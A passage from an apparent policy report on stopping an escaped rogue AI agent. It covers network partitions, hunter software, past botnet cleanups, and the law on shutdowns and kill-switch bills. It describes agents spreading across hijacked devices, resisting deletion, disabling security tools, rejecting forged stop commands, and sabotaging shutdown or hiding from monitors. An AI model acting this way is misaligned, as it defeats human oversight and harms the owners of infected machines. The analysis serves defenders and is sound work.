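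A shutdown also hurts the defenders, who use the internet to distribute patches, manage distant machines and warn one another. In the spread model, a shutdown stops the agent from crossing between disconnected areas, but it may also lower *c*, the share of infected machines that defenders clear each day. If *c* fell from 0.2 to 0.1, the ratio in the worked example would double from 3.5 to 7, and the agent would spread faster inside each area than before.

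Cutting connections would also harm other people, because banks, traffic control, emergency services and many factories rely on the internet. Vermeer expects a shutdown without preparation to do massive economic damage and seriously harm people's wellbeing, depending on which services fail and for how long.

### Planned partition

In a planned partition, parts of the network separate from the rest and keep working. A hospital that disconnects can still send an X-ray from the scanner to the ward, as long as it stores the images and runs the software on its own computers. A partition needs far less agreement than a global shutdown, since a hospital can disconnect on its own.

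The timing of a disconnection matters a great deal. Suppose a country can split 10 million machines into 1,000 equal sections. An agent starts on one machine, spreads to others at random, and occupies 70 per cent more machines each day if nobody removes it.

| Sections separate after | Infected machines | Sections with at least one | Clean sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 41 | about 40 | about 960 |
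| Two weeks | about 1,700 | about 815 | about 185 |
| Three weeks | about 69,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

The partition protects 96 per cent of the country if it is made after a week, but nobody if it is made after three. An agent that spread mostly to nearby machines would reach fewer sections, which would leave more time to partition the network. In both cases, the partition only works if organisations disconnect early.

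In May 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA launched CI Fortify, which covers sectors such as water, energy, transport and communications. It tells operators to plan for a crisis in which they can't trust phone networks, the internet or their suppliers, and in which an intruder is already inside the computers that control physical equipment, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*. The last assumption is also a good one for rogue agents, because an agent may already be inside a water company's network when the company disconnects.

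CISA wants operators to be able to disconnect those control systems from business networks and outside companies, and keep essential services going for weeks or months, according to Particle.news' *CISA Launches ‘CI Fortify’ to Help Critical Infrastructure Run for Weeks*. They should first decide which customers matter most. The American Hospital Association (2026) adds that they should document their systems, back up important files, and practise replacing equipment or running it by hand. Australia and its partners have published similar advice, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *New advice to help organisations isolate their vital OT and enabling systems* lists advanced AI among the reasons for it. So far, CISA is testing its plans with a few unnamed operators, and it intends to expand as it hires more staff.

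A hospital would need its own copies of patient records and a login system that works without a cloud company. It would also need telephones or radios that don't depend on the internet, and stocks of medicine and spare parts, since it could no longer order them online. Facebook's engineers had an emergency route into their network, but it failed along with the network, so staff have to test these arrangements by disconnecting.

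A country needs the same things on a larger scale. Its networks must be able to exchange traffic within its borders, and its resolvers need local copies of the DNS records. Banks must be able to settle payments with one another. Government services that run on foreign cloud computers need a version that runs inside the country.

Iran has spent years building such a domestic network, partly to make shutdowns easier to sustain. The network can keep government and critical services running while the country is cut off, but in January the authorities initially disabled it too. Democracies would have good reason to want a version that is harder to use for censorship.

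Somebody also has to decide when to reconnect. When Iran ended its shutdown in May, the networks that came back all reconnected within about 18 hours. That would be reckless after an outbreak, because the agent might still be running in some of the sections. In the example, about 40 sections are infected if the country separates them after a week. If even one of these rejoined before its staff had found every copy, the agent could start spreading to the 960 clean ones.

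## Software that hunts and removes rogue agents

A partition keeps a rogue agent out of the clean sections of a network, but staff still have to remove it from the infected ones. Doing that by hand on thousands of machines would take a long time, so some people suggest using software to find and remove the agent. Vermeer examined two versions of this idea. According to Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026), he thought people were proposing drastic responses without asking whether they would work or would cause as many problems as they solved.

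### Digital vermin and hunter/killer AI

Digital vermin would copy themselves from computer to computer and waste processing power on useless calculations, leaving less for a rogue agent. Vermeer credits the idea to his RAND colleague Edward Geist and compares it to cryptojacking, in which criminals secretly mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers. Vermin would not have to recognise the agent, because they would use up processing power on every computer they reached, including those not running the agent.

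Vermin would need enough hacking ability to get into new systems and stay there. Vermeer thinks this ability would be available, since a rogue agent that had spread around the world would presumably already have it. Vermin would also have to rewrite themselves to run on unfamiliar machines and to survive the agent's attempts to delete them, and he is unsure that they could. Ideally they would have a kill switch for use after the crisis, but he considers it optional because the agent might find and use it.

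Vermin would do little against an agent that runs only its harness on a hijacked machine, because a harness needs hardly any processing power. They would be more useful against a model split across weak household devices. In Zhou and Freeman's test, 15 TV boxes shared one model, so vermin that filled the memory of one box could stall the other 14.

Hunter/killer AI would search for and delete copies of the rogue agent. It would need the same hacking ability as vermin and enough skill to beat an opponent that adapts. It would also have to stay under human control or have goals that reliably match people's. Vermeer suspects that no system could be both strong enough and controllable. A hunter that waits for permission at every step may lose to an agent that doesn't, but giving it the same independence could let it go rogue too. A second AI could supervise the hunter, but he thinks this might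 make the hunter too weak to compete.

Computing power might make up for those limits. A rogue agent has to find machines and break through their defences, while governments and companies could give hunting software whole data centres. The 1.8 million devices in the Kimwolf botnet would cost about $100 million at the price of the TV boxes in the test, whereas 50,000 AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $1.5 billion. Price is a crude measure of computing power, but it probably understates the gap, because the TV boxes also have to work together over home internet connections.

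This advantage would help a hunter find security flaws and plan its attacks, but the hunter would still have to get into the TV boxes. The hunter would also depend on the network. Vermeer suggests using AI tools before shutting down the internet, and the order matters because a hunter whose model runs in a distant data centre stops working on any machine that loses its connection.

Vermeer calls AI tools highly speculative but considers them more likely to work than a nuclear pulse or an internet shutdown. Better evidence comes from attempts to clean up other people's computers with ordinary software.

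### A worm that repaired computers

In August 2003 the Blaster worm infected more than 100,000 Windows computers within a week. A second worm, Welchia, appeared on 18 August, a week after Blaster. It broke in through the same flaw, deleted Blaster if it was there, and tried to install Microsoft's patch. Its author has never been identified. Welchia was close to what Vermeer means by a hunter, though it used no AI.

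Welchia did a lot of damage. It flooded networks with messages as it searched for new machines, and Time's *Attack Of The World Wide Worms* explains that a network could also go down if many of its computers fetched the patch at once. Rowe (2003), an administrator at Oakland University, reported in *Urgent* that the worm "effectively stopped all traffic" there. *Welchia Hits State Department Computers* (Naraine, 2003) reports that in September the worm slowed the system the US State Department used to screen visa applicants, which was out of action for a few hours.

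The US Navy's antivirus software already recognised Blaster and had kept it out, but staff were still testing the patch because earlier patches had caused problems. Welchia then infected thousands of the Navy's computers and brought web services on 50,000 of them almost to a standstill, Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reports. The Navy and its contractors contained it within days. Although Welchia was meant to protect computers from Blaster, it did more harm to the Navy than Blaster had, and staff had to spend time removing it.

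Nobody has a good count of the machines that Welchia reached. Van Dussen (2004), in *Nachi/Welchia Aftermath*, a message to other network operators, guessed thousands or perhaps millions, and estimated that people had cleaned only 20 to 30 per cent of them. The rest stopped because Welchia's author had programmed it to remove itself when a computer restarted after 1 January 2004. This kill switch needed no outside signal that someone could fake or block, but it took more than four months to work, and a rogue agent that captured a copy of a hunter could remove the date.

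Early in 2004 a new version appeared that also removed a different worm, MyDoom. DShield's *Nachia B Worm, Microsoft XML* shows about 70,000 additional sources scanning the internet within two days. By then security researchers had largely turned against defensive worms. In *msblast.d and a review of defensive worms* (2003), Weaver wrote that the Navy's experience should be "the final nail in the coffin".

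Welchia was badly designed. A careful team could make a repair worm that spread more slowly and tested its patch first, but that worm would have to catch a fast agent while spreading slowly. Blaster also outlasted Welchia, which was built to remove it. More than 200,000 IP addresses were still sending Blaster's attacks in August and September 2004, although one computer can use several addresses over time.

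### Blocking a botnet's orders

Defenders have also tried to cut botnets off from the people who control them. Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, infected Windows computers whose owners had not installed a month-old patch. One security company estimated that it reached 15 million machines at its peak, though others thought that figure was too high. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study paid for by the US Department of Homeland Security, describes the response.

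Every computer infected with the Conficker worm calculated a list of 250 domain names each day and checked them for new instructions, so the worm's author could take control by registering any one of them. Researchers worked out how the list was calculated, and the Conficker Working Group, an alliance of companies, academics and domain registries, then registered the names first and pointed them at its own servers, a method known as sinkholing. This kept the author out, but the group could not instruct the worm to delete itself because Conficker used encryption to reject instructions from anyone but its author.

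The Conficker group had to keep registering domain names because the worm generated new ones every day. In late 2008 the security company FireEye had registered the names used by another botnet, Srizbi, for about two weeks, but it ran short of money and Srizbi's authors took back control. The Conficker group lasted longer partly because ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names, waived its fees.

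Conficker's author responded in February 2009 with a version that produced 50,000 domain names a day, with more than 100 country and other endings. Each infected computer tried 500 of them. Even if the group had blocked 99 per cent of the names and the author had registered the remaining 500, a computer trying 500 at random would have had a 99 per cent chance of reaching at least one of the author's. The group had less than three weeks to persuade the registries of about 110 countries and territories to help, and nearly all of them did. But infected computers could now also pass updates directly to one another, which blocking names could not prevent. In April the author used this route to install software that sold fake antivirus products.

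Nearly a million computers upgraded to the new version, some of them after the group overlooked two domain names in March. The group also shut down a few legitimate websites by mistake and had to restore them. One of the calculated domain names belonged to Southwest Airlines, which had to redirect it to keep millions of infected computers from swamping its website.

The group kept the author from commanding most of the botnet, but it considered its inability to clean the infected computers its biggest failure. A year after the worm appeared, between 5 and 13 million machines still had its older versions. Van Eeten, of Delft University of Technology, and colleagues found nearly a million infected machines six years after the sinkholing began, although the attackers had abandoned the botnet and several countries had run clean-up campaigns. CyberScoop's *Conficker worm still spreading despite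 being nearly 10 years old* reports over 2.5 million infections in 2017, a figure that may count some machines more than once.

It isn't clear how much of the containment was due to the group. According to the Rendon Group's study, the malware's author did not seem to have tried very hard and may have been frightened off by the publicity.

### Telling malware to delete itself

Police can sometimes use a botnet's own control servers to remove it. In January 2021 police forces from several countries seized the servers of Emotet, a criminal botnet that had infected about 1.6 million computers in under ten months. They used the servers to send infected computers a replacement file that removed Emotet on 25 April. The file did not remove other malware that Emotet had installed, and Emotet's operators began rebuilding the botnet in November.

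PlugX, a spying program that one Chinese group had adapted to spread on USB drives, was an easier target. Its operators had abandoned one of its control servers, and researchers at the French security company Sekoia took over the server's internet address for $7. *Unplugging PlugX* (Aime and Meslay, 2024) reports connections from 2.5 million addresses in more than 170 countries over six months, with 90,000 to 100,000 addresses on a typical day. This version of PlugX would delete itself when sent a built-in command.

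Between August 2024 and 3 January 2025, the FBI, with court approval, sent a command that removed the PlugX malware from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States, according to the Justice Department. Help Net Security's *FBI removed PlugX malware from U.S. computers* (2025) reports that the FBI tested the command and found that it did not affect the computers' normal functions. The owners did not know about the removal until the FBI informed them afterwards through their internet providers. Schneier's *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers* (2025) notes that at least 45,000 US IP addresses had contacted the malware's server since September 2023. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one computer can use many addresses, but many infected machines were probably switched off or already clean when the FBI sent the command.

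French police and Sekoia led the international operation. Of the 34 countries that asked for data on their infected networks, 22 were interested in remote removal and only ten carried it out. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports a total of 59,475 delete commands sent to 5,539 addresses. According to SecurityWeek's *Self-Spreading PlugX USB Drive Malware Plagues Over 90k IP Addresses*, the command could also clean a USB drive, but only if it was plugged in at the time. An infected drive that was unplugged could start the infection again.

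Defenders often only redirect traffic from infected devices. Germany seized the control servers of BADBOX, a botnet of cheap consumer devices, in December 2024. Since March 2025, the nonprofit Shadowserver has redirected traffic from nearly 3 million devices in its successor, BADBOX 2.0, according to NCSC Ireland. Criminals infected some of the devices before they were sold, so the owners may have no clean version of the software to restore.

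### What would change with an AI agent

The PlugX removal worked because the malware accepted commands from whoever controlled a certain address, and one of those commands made it delete itself. A rogue agent would probably have neither weakness. Its copies could find each other through any website that accepts messages, as OpenAI's agents did in July, and could use digital signatures to reject forged commands. Seizing one such website would disrupt them, but they could agree on another.

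An agent might be easier to mislead than Conficker, though, because a language model reads text and decides what to do about it, whereas Conficker could only check whether an instruction was genuine. Agents enter decoys even after remarking that they look like traps, so a planted message might persuade some copies to stop or reveal where the others are. This would be unreliable, since a trick that fools one copy may fail on the next or stop working once the copies warn each other.

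Antivirus software has traditionally recognised malware by signatures, which are fixed pieces of its code. The Navy's software caught Blaster but missed Welchia, which infected thousands of machines before the supplier wrote a new signature. An agent could rewrite its harness on every machine, so software hunting it would have to judge programs by what they do, which produces false alarms. A weights file is harder to disguise because of its size, but many people have the same file for legitimate reasons.

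Conficker also defended itself. One version checked every second for security tools and shut them down, blocked the websites of antivirus companies and disabled Windows updates. Another closed the flaw it had entered through, leaving a back door for itself. An agent could do all this and also adapt its defenses to a particular hunter. Conficker's author took weeks to answer each of the group's moves, which gave the group time to negotiate with registries, but an agent might need only hours. Some members of the group also feared that the author was reading their mailing list, and an agent that had broken into one member's email could read such a list too.

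Machines that a cleanup misses matter far more with an agent than with a worm like Conficker. The last million machines infected with Conficker did little harm because they never received orders, but an agent doesn't need orders. If an agent still held a million machines and grew by 70 per cent a day, the rate in the earlier example where nobody removes it, it would pass ten million within five days.

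A hunter would therefore have to be fast as well as thorough. In the same example, with no immune machines, defenders have to clear more than 70 per cent of infected machines a day for the outbreak to shrink, which means finding a typical copy in about 34 hours. The PlugX removals took months, against malware that did not resist. Patching the remaining machines at the same time, as Welchia was designed to do, would give the hunter longer.

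Most of Vermeer's conflict between strength and control comes from sending a hunter into computers without their owners' permission. A company can install a hunter on its own computers with full administrator rights, so the hunter does not need to be able to hack or to copy itself elsewhere. Staff can let it disconnect a machine at once but require approval before it deletes anything. If it makes a mistake, they can restore the machine from a backup. Such a hunter is a stronger form of the security software that companies already use, and it could use data-centre computing power.

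A removal tool would reach only the computers of people who install it. Microsoft reported that its Blaster removal tool had cleaned 8 million computers in January 2004, yet researchers monitoring the internet saw hardly any drop in Blaster's attacks that month. They concluded that the owners of the computers still infected did not know or did not care. A rogue agent would last longest on machines like these, including the TV boxes, and somebody would have to send in software without the owner's consent to remove it.

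## Who may lawfully order a shutdown

Defenders need legal authority to shut down a rogue agent, because the computers it runs on usually belong to someone else. A shutdown is easiest to justify when the site is in the responders' own country and its owner agrees. It is harder to justify if the owner refuses, and hardest if the site is abroad, where the government that wants the shutdown normally has no authority. Among domestic laws, US law matters most because many of the leading AI companies are American. British law shows how differently another country can handle the same emergency.

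### A site whose owner agrees

Whether an ordinary shutdown is lawful depends mostly on the owner's consent. A company may cut the power to its own data centre or sign a contract that lets a government or security firm do so. The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, punishes access or damage without authorisation, so a firm that deletes an agent with the owner's permission doesn't break it. Customers who rent the computers may sue over lost work unless their contracts allow for a shutdown.

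An emitter is different because its radio energy travels beyond the owner's land. The Communications Act of 1934 requires a licence to transmit and forbids wilful interference with licensed radio services. A pulse that could crash a server might also knock out mobile phones and ambulance radios nearby, so a company that fired one in its own car park would probably break both rules. The Federal Communications Commission, which enforces the Act, bans the sale and use of signal jammers, with no exception for private property or local police. Britain's Wireless Telegraphy Act 2006 also makes it a crime to transmit without a licence or to interfere deliberately with radio communications.

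The US rules allow for the federal government's own transmitters, so it could install emitters, but a company or a city could not, even if every neighbour agreed. This is an obstacle to Critch's hope that many companies and public bodies would each do part of the work. Congress would have to change the law before they could install emitters, whereas a remotely controlled circuit breaker needs only a contract.

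### A site whose owner refuses

A private company that breaks into a hijacked TV box to delete an agent commits a crime, even if the box's owner would welcome it. In 2017 Tom Graves, a Republican congressman from Georgia, proposed letting victims of an attack pursue the intruder into other people's networks, but Congress never passed his bill. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act exempts authorised work by police and intelligence agencies.

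The Act applies poorly to electromagnetic emitters. Its rule on deliberate damage covers people who send a program, code or command to a computer, and a pulse is arguably none of these. A private person who used an emitter would more likely be charged with destroying property, as well as with the radio offences.

Federal agents usually need a warrant. Since December 2016, Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure has let a single judge authorise remote access to computers across the country if somebody has damaged machines in at least five judicial districts, or has used technology to conceal where the machines are. The FBI removed PlugX from American computers under nine such warrants. Judges have accepted that agents may delete malware under this rule, but it covers only searching computers and seizing or copying their information, so it gives no obvious authority to burn out the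 computer itself.

A warrant also requires a crime, and a truly rogue agent may not have committed one. Computer damage is a crime when someone causes it knowingly or intentionally, but a program is not a person, and its developer may not have intended any damage. No court has ruled on such a case. In practice, investigators would seldom know at the start that nobody was behind the attack, so they could probably persuade a judge that a human hacker was the likely cause. Their legal position would weaken as they learned that no human was responsible.

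Police can act without a warrant when there is no time to get one. In 1978 the Supreme Court accepted that firefighters may enter a burning building without a warrant, and a judge might well treat a fast-spreading agent as a similar emergency. But that exception covers entry and search and doesn't settle how much the police may destroy.

In Britain, police who want to break into a computer need a warrant under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. A senior police officer issues the warrant and an independent judicial commissioner has to approve it. In urgent cases the commissioner can decide up to three working days later. These warrants are for obtaining information, so a government that wanted to wipe or wreck thousands of machines would probably use its emergency powers instead.

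### Emergency powers and compensation

Section 706 of the Communications Act allows the US president, after proclaiming a national emergency, to suspend the Federal Communications Commission's rules on devices that emit radio waves, and to close radio stations or take them over. To close facilities for wire communication, which would include many of the cables that carry internet traffic, the president has to proclaim a war or a threat of war involving the United States. An attack by a rogue agent that no country had sent would not clearly be either, but a president who wanted to act could call it a threat of war until someone proved otherwise.

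Under a 2015 law, once the president declares a grid security emergency, the energy secretary can give power companies orders that last up to 15 days at a time. The orders have to protect the grid, so the secretary could probably have a data centre disconnected if an agent there were attacking power stations, but not if it were emptying bank accounts.

British ministers have a much broader power. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets them make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or security. Those regulations may provide for the destruction of property, "with or without compensation". Ministers must show that the matter is urgent and that ordinary law is too slow or too weak. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. No government has used this power,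 even during the Covid-19 pandemic.

On paper, Britain could lawfully order the destruction of a refusing owner's computers within hours, while an American president would have to combine several narrower laws. In exchange for such speed, democracies tend to want a short time limit and a vote soon afterwards, as the British power shows.

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use, but courts have made exceptions for emergencies. In the 1920s, Virginia ordered owners to cut down red cedar trees carrying a fungus that did little harm to the cedars but ruined nearby apple orchards. The Supreme Court held in *Miller v. Schoene* (1928) that the state owed the owners nothing for the trees. Owners of computers that a rogue agent has infected would be in much the same position, since they have done nothing wrong and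 the harm falls on other people.

American and British courts have disagreed about whether a government must compensate owners for property it destroys in wartime. Both countries blew up oil installations in Asia during the Second World War to keep them from Japan. The US Supreme Court refused the owners compensation in 1952. Britain's highest court ruled in 1964 that the government had to pay, but Parliament passed a law the next year that cancelled the debt retroactively.

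American law has not entirely settled whether the government must pay for private property it destroys. In 2023 a federal appeals court held that a Texas city owed a woman nothing under the Fifth Amendment after police wrecked her house to reach a fugitive. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024, but two justices wrote that the question was important and the Court had not resolved it. If the government has to pay, destroying the example data centre described earlier costs it $1.5 billion. If not, the owner bears that loss, and the official who gives the order has less reason to look for a way to cut the power instead.

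### Who could press the button under the 2026 proposals

The relevant existing laws cover property, radio and crime, and none was written with rogue AI in mind. Since the Hugging Face break-in, US politicians have proposed several laws that address rogue agents.

| Measure | Who could order a shutdown | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | The homeland security secretary | In a House committee |
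| AI Emergency Button Act | The company that develops the model | A senator blocked fast passage in September |
| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary, who could suspend a company's AI development | In the House, with changes under discussion |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Nobody; a standards agency would write guidelines | Sponsors announced it in September |
| California's order of 18 September | Nobody; the order asked for recommendations | Officials have delivered them, but there is no law yet |

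The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, gives the most detailed answer. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July. It would require developers to keep the ability to stop a model from answering requests, cut off particular users, and shut the model down. After consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, the homeland security secretary, acting through the head of the cybersecurity agency CISA, could order a company to take these steps.

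The secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had happened. Covered incidents include a model sabotaging an order to shut it down, hiding its actions from a monitor, or obtaining its own weights without permission. They also include any unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage. The secretary's order would have to be proportionate, and the secretary could start with a milder step than a full shutdown. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* says that the company would carry out the order itself and that the department would get no access to its servers.

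A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as denied. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. A company that defied an order would risk a fine of up to $20 million a day. That would ruin the smallest company the bill covers, which earns $500 million a year from its model, or about $1.4 million a day. A company that earned $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, could afford to pay the fine for some time.

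The bill would probably not have helped in July. It covers only companies that offer a model to outside customers and earn that $500 million from it, and the model that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased. It also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the attack began inside such a test. The exclusion may be less of an obstacle than the customer rule, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and the agents had left theirs. The department could loosen the customer rule itself, because the bill lets it redefine each year which companies and systems are covered, but only Congress could change the exclusion for tests.

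A larger gap is that the order goes to the developer, who cannot switch off an agent that has taken the weights or runs on an open model. The bill requires a company under an order to preserve the weights and records. That is sensible for investigators, but it means the bill aims to contain the agent rather than eradicate it.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, made a different objection in *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (Reason, 2026). He thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law immediately against a cyberattack, and he expects companies to treat the legal minimum as good enough instead of competing on safety. His point about speed is sound, because the bill gives companies 15 days to report an incident. In the spread model, an agent that grows by 70 per cent a day goes from one machine to about 2,900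 in that time. His prediction about competition is harder to assess, and companies that already keep good off switches would lose little if the law required them.

Whoever has the power to order a shutdown must judge evidence quickly. Markwayne Mullin, who would have held that power in November, blamed AI for a series of computer failures based on a claim from one unnamed contact. The bill's requirement to consult two other departments offers modest protection against that sort of mistake.

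On 9 November Lieu said Congress could pass the bill before its session ended, but on 26 November it was still in the Homeland Security Committee. Lieu joins the House Democratic leadership in January, which should help a new version of the bill.

The AI Emergency Button Act, sponsored by Republican senator John Kennedy, would require any company that sells an advanced model in the United States to build a kill switch, which the company, not the government, would control. On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, another Republican, objected and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Paul offered a study committee instead, which Kennedy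 rejected as a delay. The bill would give nobody the power to overrule a company that doesn't want to stop its agents, and it would change little at companies that already want to.

According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the Stop Rogue AI Act would ask the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write guidelines on how organisations should keep track of agents, verify who built them and monitor what they do. The guidelines would make rogue agents easier to recognise, but the bill would give no one the power to order a shutdown. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, announced it on 9 September and had not formally introduced it a week later. The same article describes the FRONTIER Act, under which the commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic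 risk". The secretary could use that power on a developer before an agent escapes, but it would do little about an agent that has already escaped.

The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued on 18 September, gave a state agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the law, including a possible "kill switch" whose effectiveness independent inspectors would verify. In 2024 the governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026).

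The recommendations go further than the order did. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposes that the state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could use this power when a company refused to contain its own system, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control, and would have to use the least restrictive measure that worked. A shutdown order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it.

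California would also cut the deadline for reporting a serious incident from 15 days to 48 hours. The agent in the example would have reached about three machines after 48 hours, compared with 2,900 after 15 days. The shorter deadline may do more for containment than the shutdown power itself.

None of this is law. On 1 December, Newsom said he would issue another order the following week so that agencies could prepare for bills that lawmakers had drafted but not passed. His successor, Xavier Becerra, wants "real shutdown authority" in the law, according to *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026).

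The US government has already shown it can halt a model without any of these bills. In June 2026 it directed Anthropic to stop foreign use of its Mythos and Fable models. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) treats this step as further evidence that the country needs a more stable system of regulation. The government relied on export controls, which are meant to keep technology from foreigners and happened to work here because the company obeyed.

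### A site abroad

A government's power to enforce its laws stops at its border, as an international court held in 1927 in a dispute between France and Turkey over a collision at sea. Another country can consent to foreign enforcement on its territory, as ten countries did when they let French police and the security company Sekoia remove PlugX malware from machines there. Without that consent, officials who delete software on a foreign computer may be violating the other country's sovereignty.

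States disagree about how strictly sovereignty applies online. Britain's attorney general said in 2018 that international law does not separately ban breaching another state's sovereignty through computers, though it does ban coercing another state in its own affairs. France said the next year that a cyberattack with effects on French territory could breach its sovereignty. Quietly removing a rogue agent from a TV box in another country may therefore be lawful on the British view but probably not on the French one, even if the removal prevents harm.

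A pulse that destroys computers is much more clearly a use of force, because governments broadly agree that causing serious physical destruction by any means counts as force. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against one another. A state may do so only in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", or when the Security Council authorises it.

It is unclear whether a rogue agent can commit an armed attack when no state sent it. Since the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States and some of its allies have claimed a right to strike an armed group inside a country that is "unwilling or unable" to stop it. Many other states reject that claim, and the International Court of Justice referred in 2004 to self-defence against an attack by one state on another. Even the states that accept the claim have human groups in mind. But the *Tallinn Manual*, a guide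 to international law on cyber operations, reports a majority view among its experts that the attacker's intention is irrelevant and only the scale and effects of an attack matter. If that view is right, an agent that killed thousands of people might trigger the right of self-defence even though nobody had decided to attack anyone.

Self-defence would justify few attacks on an agent running in another country. Force in self-defence has to be necessary, so the victim state must first ask the host country to deal with the agent, if there is time. If the host government can have the data centre's power cut in an hour, a missile strike isn't necessary. The self-defence argument has real weight only if the host government protects the agent or has lost control of the site.

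International law also recognises a plea of necessity, which excuses a state for breaking an obligation in an emergency. The United Nations' International Law Commission set out its conditions in 2001. The act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger, and it must not seriously damage an essential interest of the other state. A state cannot use the plea if it helped cause the danger, and it may still have to pay compensation.

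The best-known example is the *Torrey Canyon*, a tanker registered in Liberia that ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, in March 1967 and began leaking oil. After other measures failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn off the oil, and no country protested. Two years later, states agreed on a treaty that let coastal countries act against such wrecks on the high seas.

A country that deleted a rogue agent from foreign computers could make a similar argument, but it would have trouble meeting some of the conditions. Acting alone isn't the only way if the other government would delete the agent when asked. Wiping hospital computers may damage an essential interest. And if the agent escaped from an American laboratory that the US government had chosen not to regulate, other states would say the United States had contributed to the danger. The plea can't excuse aggression, so it may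 help justify a deletion command but would do almost nothing to justify a strike.

The Security Council could authorise action that a single state may not take alone. In 2014 it declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security, so such a threat doesn't have to come from a human enemy. But it didn't authorise force against Ebola, and any of the five permanent members could veto a resolution on an agent inside its own borders.

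The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty forbids nuclear test explosions "or any other nuclear explosion" in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which covers a nuclear explosion meant to stop a rogue AI. The United States has maintained that the treaty doesn't restrict the use of nuclear weapons in war, but to rely on that position it would have to identify whom it was at war with. A party can withdraw if extraordinary events endanger its supreme interests, but it must give three months' notice, which is too long in an outbreak. China never joined the treaty.

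The law is more permissive when a country only disconnects itself. Under the constitution of the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for communications, a state may suspend international services if it immediately notifies the other members. It may also cut off private communications that appear dangerous to its security. The constitution also forbids radio stations to cause harmful interference to other countries' services, so using an emitter near a border could breach it. States have more freedom with military transmitters but should follow that rule as far as possible.

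### Asking for consent in advance

Most of the difficulty of ordering a shutdown in another country disappears if that country's government agrees, and agreement is far easier to reach before an outbreak than during one. One reply to Critch in 2022 was that getting the world to agree to his network was "obviously impossible".

An agreement that every country must join may be unrealistic, but useful agreements have often started without some of the countries that mattered most. France and China both stayed out of the 1963 test ban, yet France stopped testing in the atmosphere in 1974 and China in 1980. Containment doesn't need every country. An agent confined to a few states would be dangerous, but other countries could clear their own machines and limit connections to those states. Agreement on emitters would be much harder to reach, because each government would have to accept weapons in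 its own cities that might one day fire by mistake.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a draft treaty in November 2025 called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, roughly a twentieth of the estimated total for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Countries would also move any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into sites that inspectors could monitor.

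Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the same institute use the term "Off Switch" for everything needed to make such a halt possible, including laws, institutions and ways to track chips. They want governments to build it before agreeing on when to use it. Their switch would stop the development of dangerous AI everywhere, whereas a kill switch stops one system.

A system like that would help against escaped agents too, since inspectors would know where the large groups of chips were and could have one shut down. It would miss many agents running on hardware below the threshold. Sixteen H100s have about 1.3 terabytes of fast memory, just enough for a model with a trillion weights at one byte each, so an agent could run a copy on hardware that nobody has to declare. The worms on household devices need far less hardware. A treaty also can't recall the open models that people have already downloaded.

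The main question for any such treaty is why a country that thinks it is winning would sign. Supporters answer that losing control of a superintelligence would be as bad for the winner as for everyone else. A government that doubts the danger won't be persuaded, and one that believes in it may still doubt that its rival will comply, which is why so much of the draft concerns verification.

A narrower agreement could give each government a switch over the other's computers. The United States and China might fit their largest data centres with chips that needed a licence from both capitals every week. Either could then stop a runaway system in the other's territory without sending anything across the border. Each would hesitate to use the switch, because the other could retaliate in kind. But each would have to trust that the other had not hidden unlicensed chips. The switch would also be a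 tempting weapon in a crisis over Taiwan. If only one side held a switch, the other would see it as a means of sabotage. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether chips it sold there could be shut down remotely.

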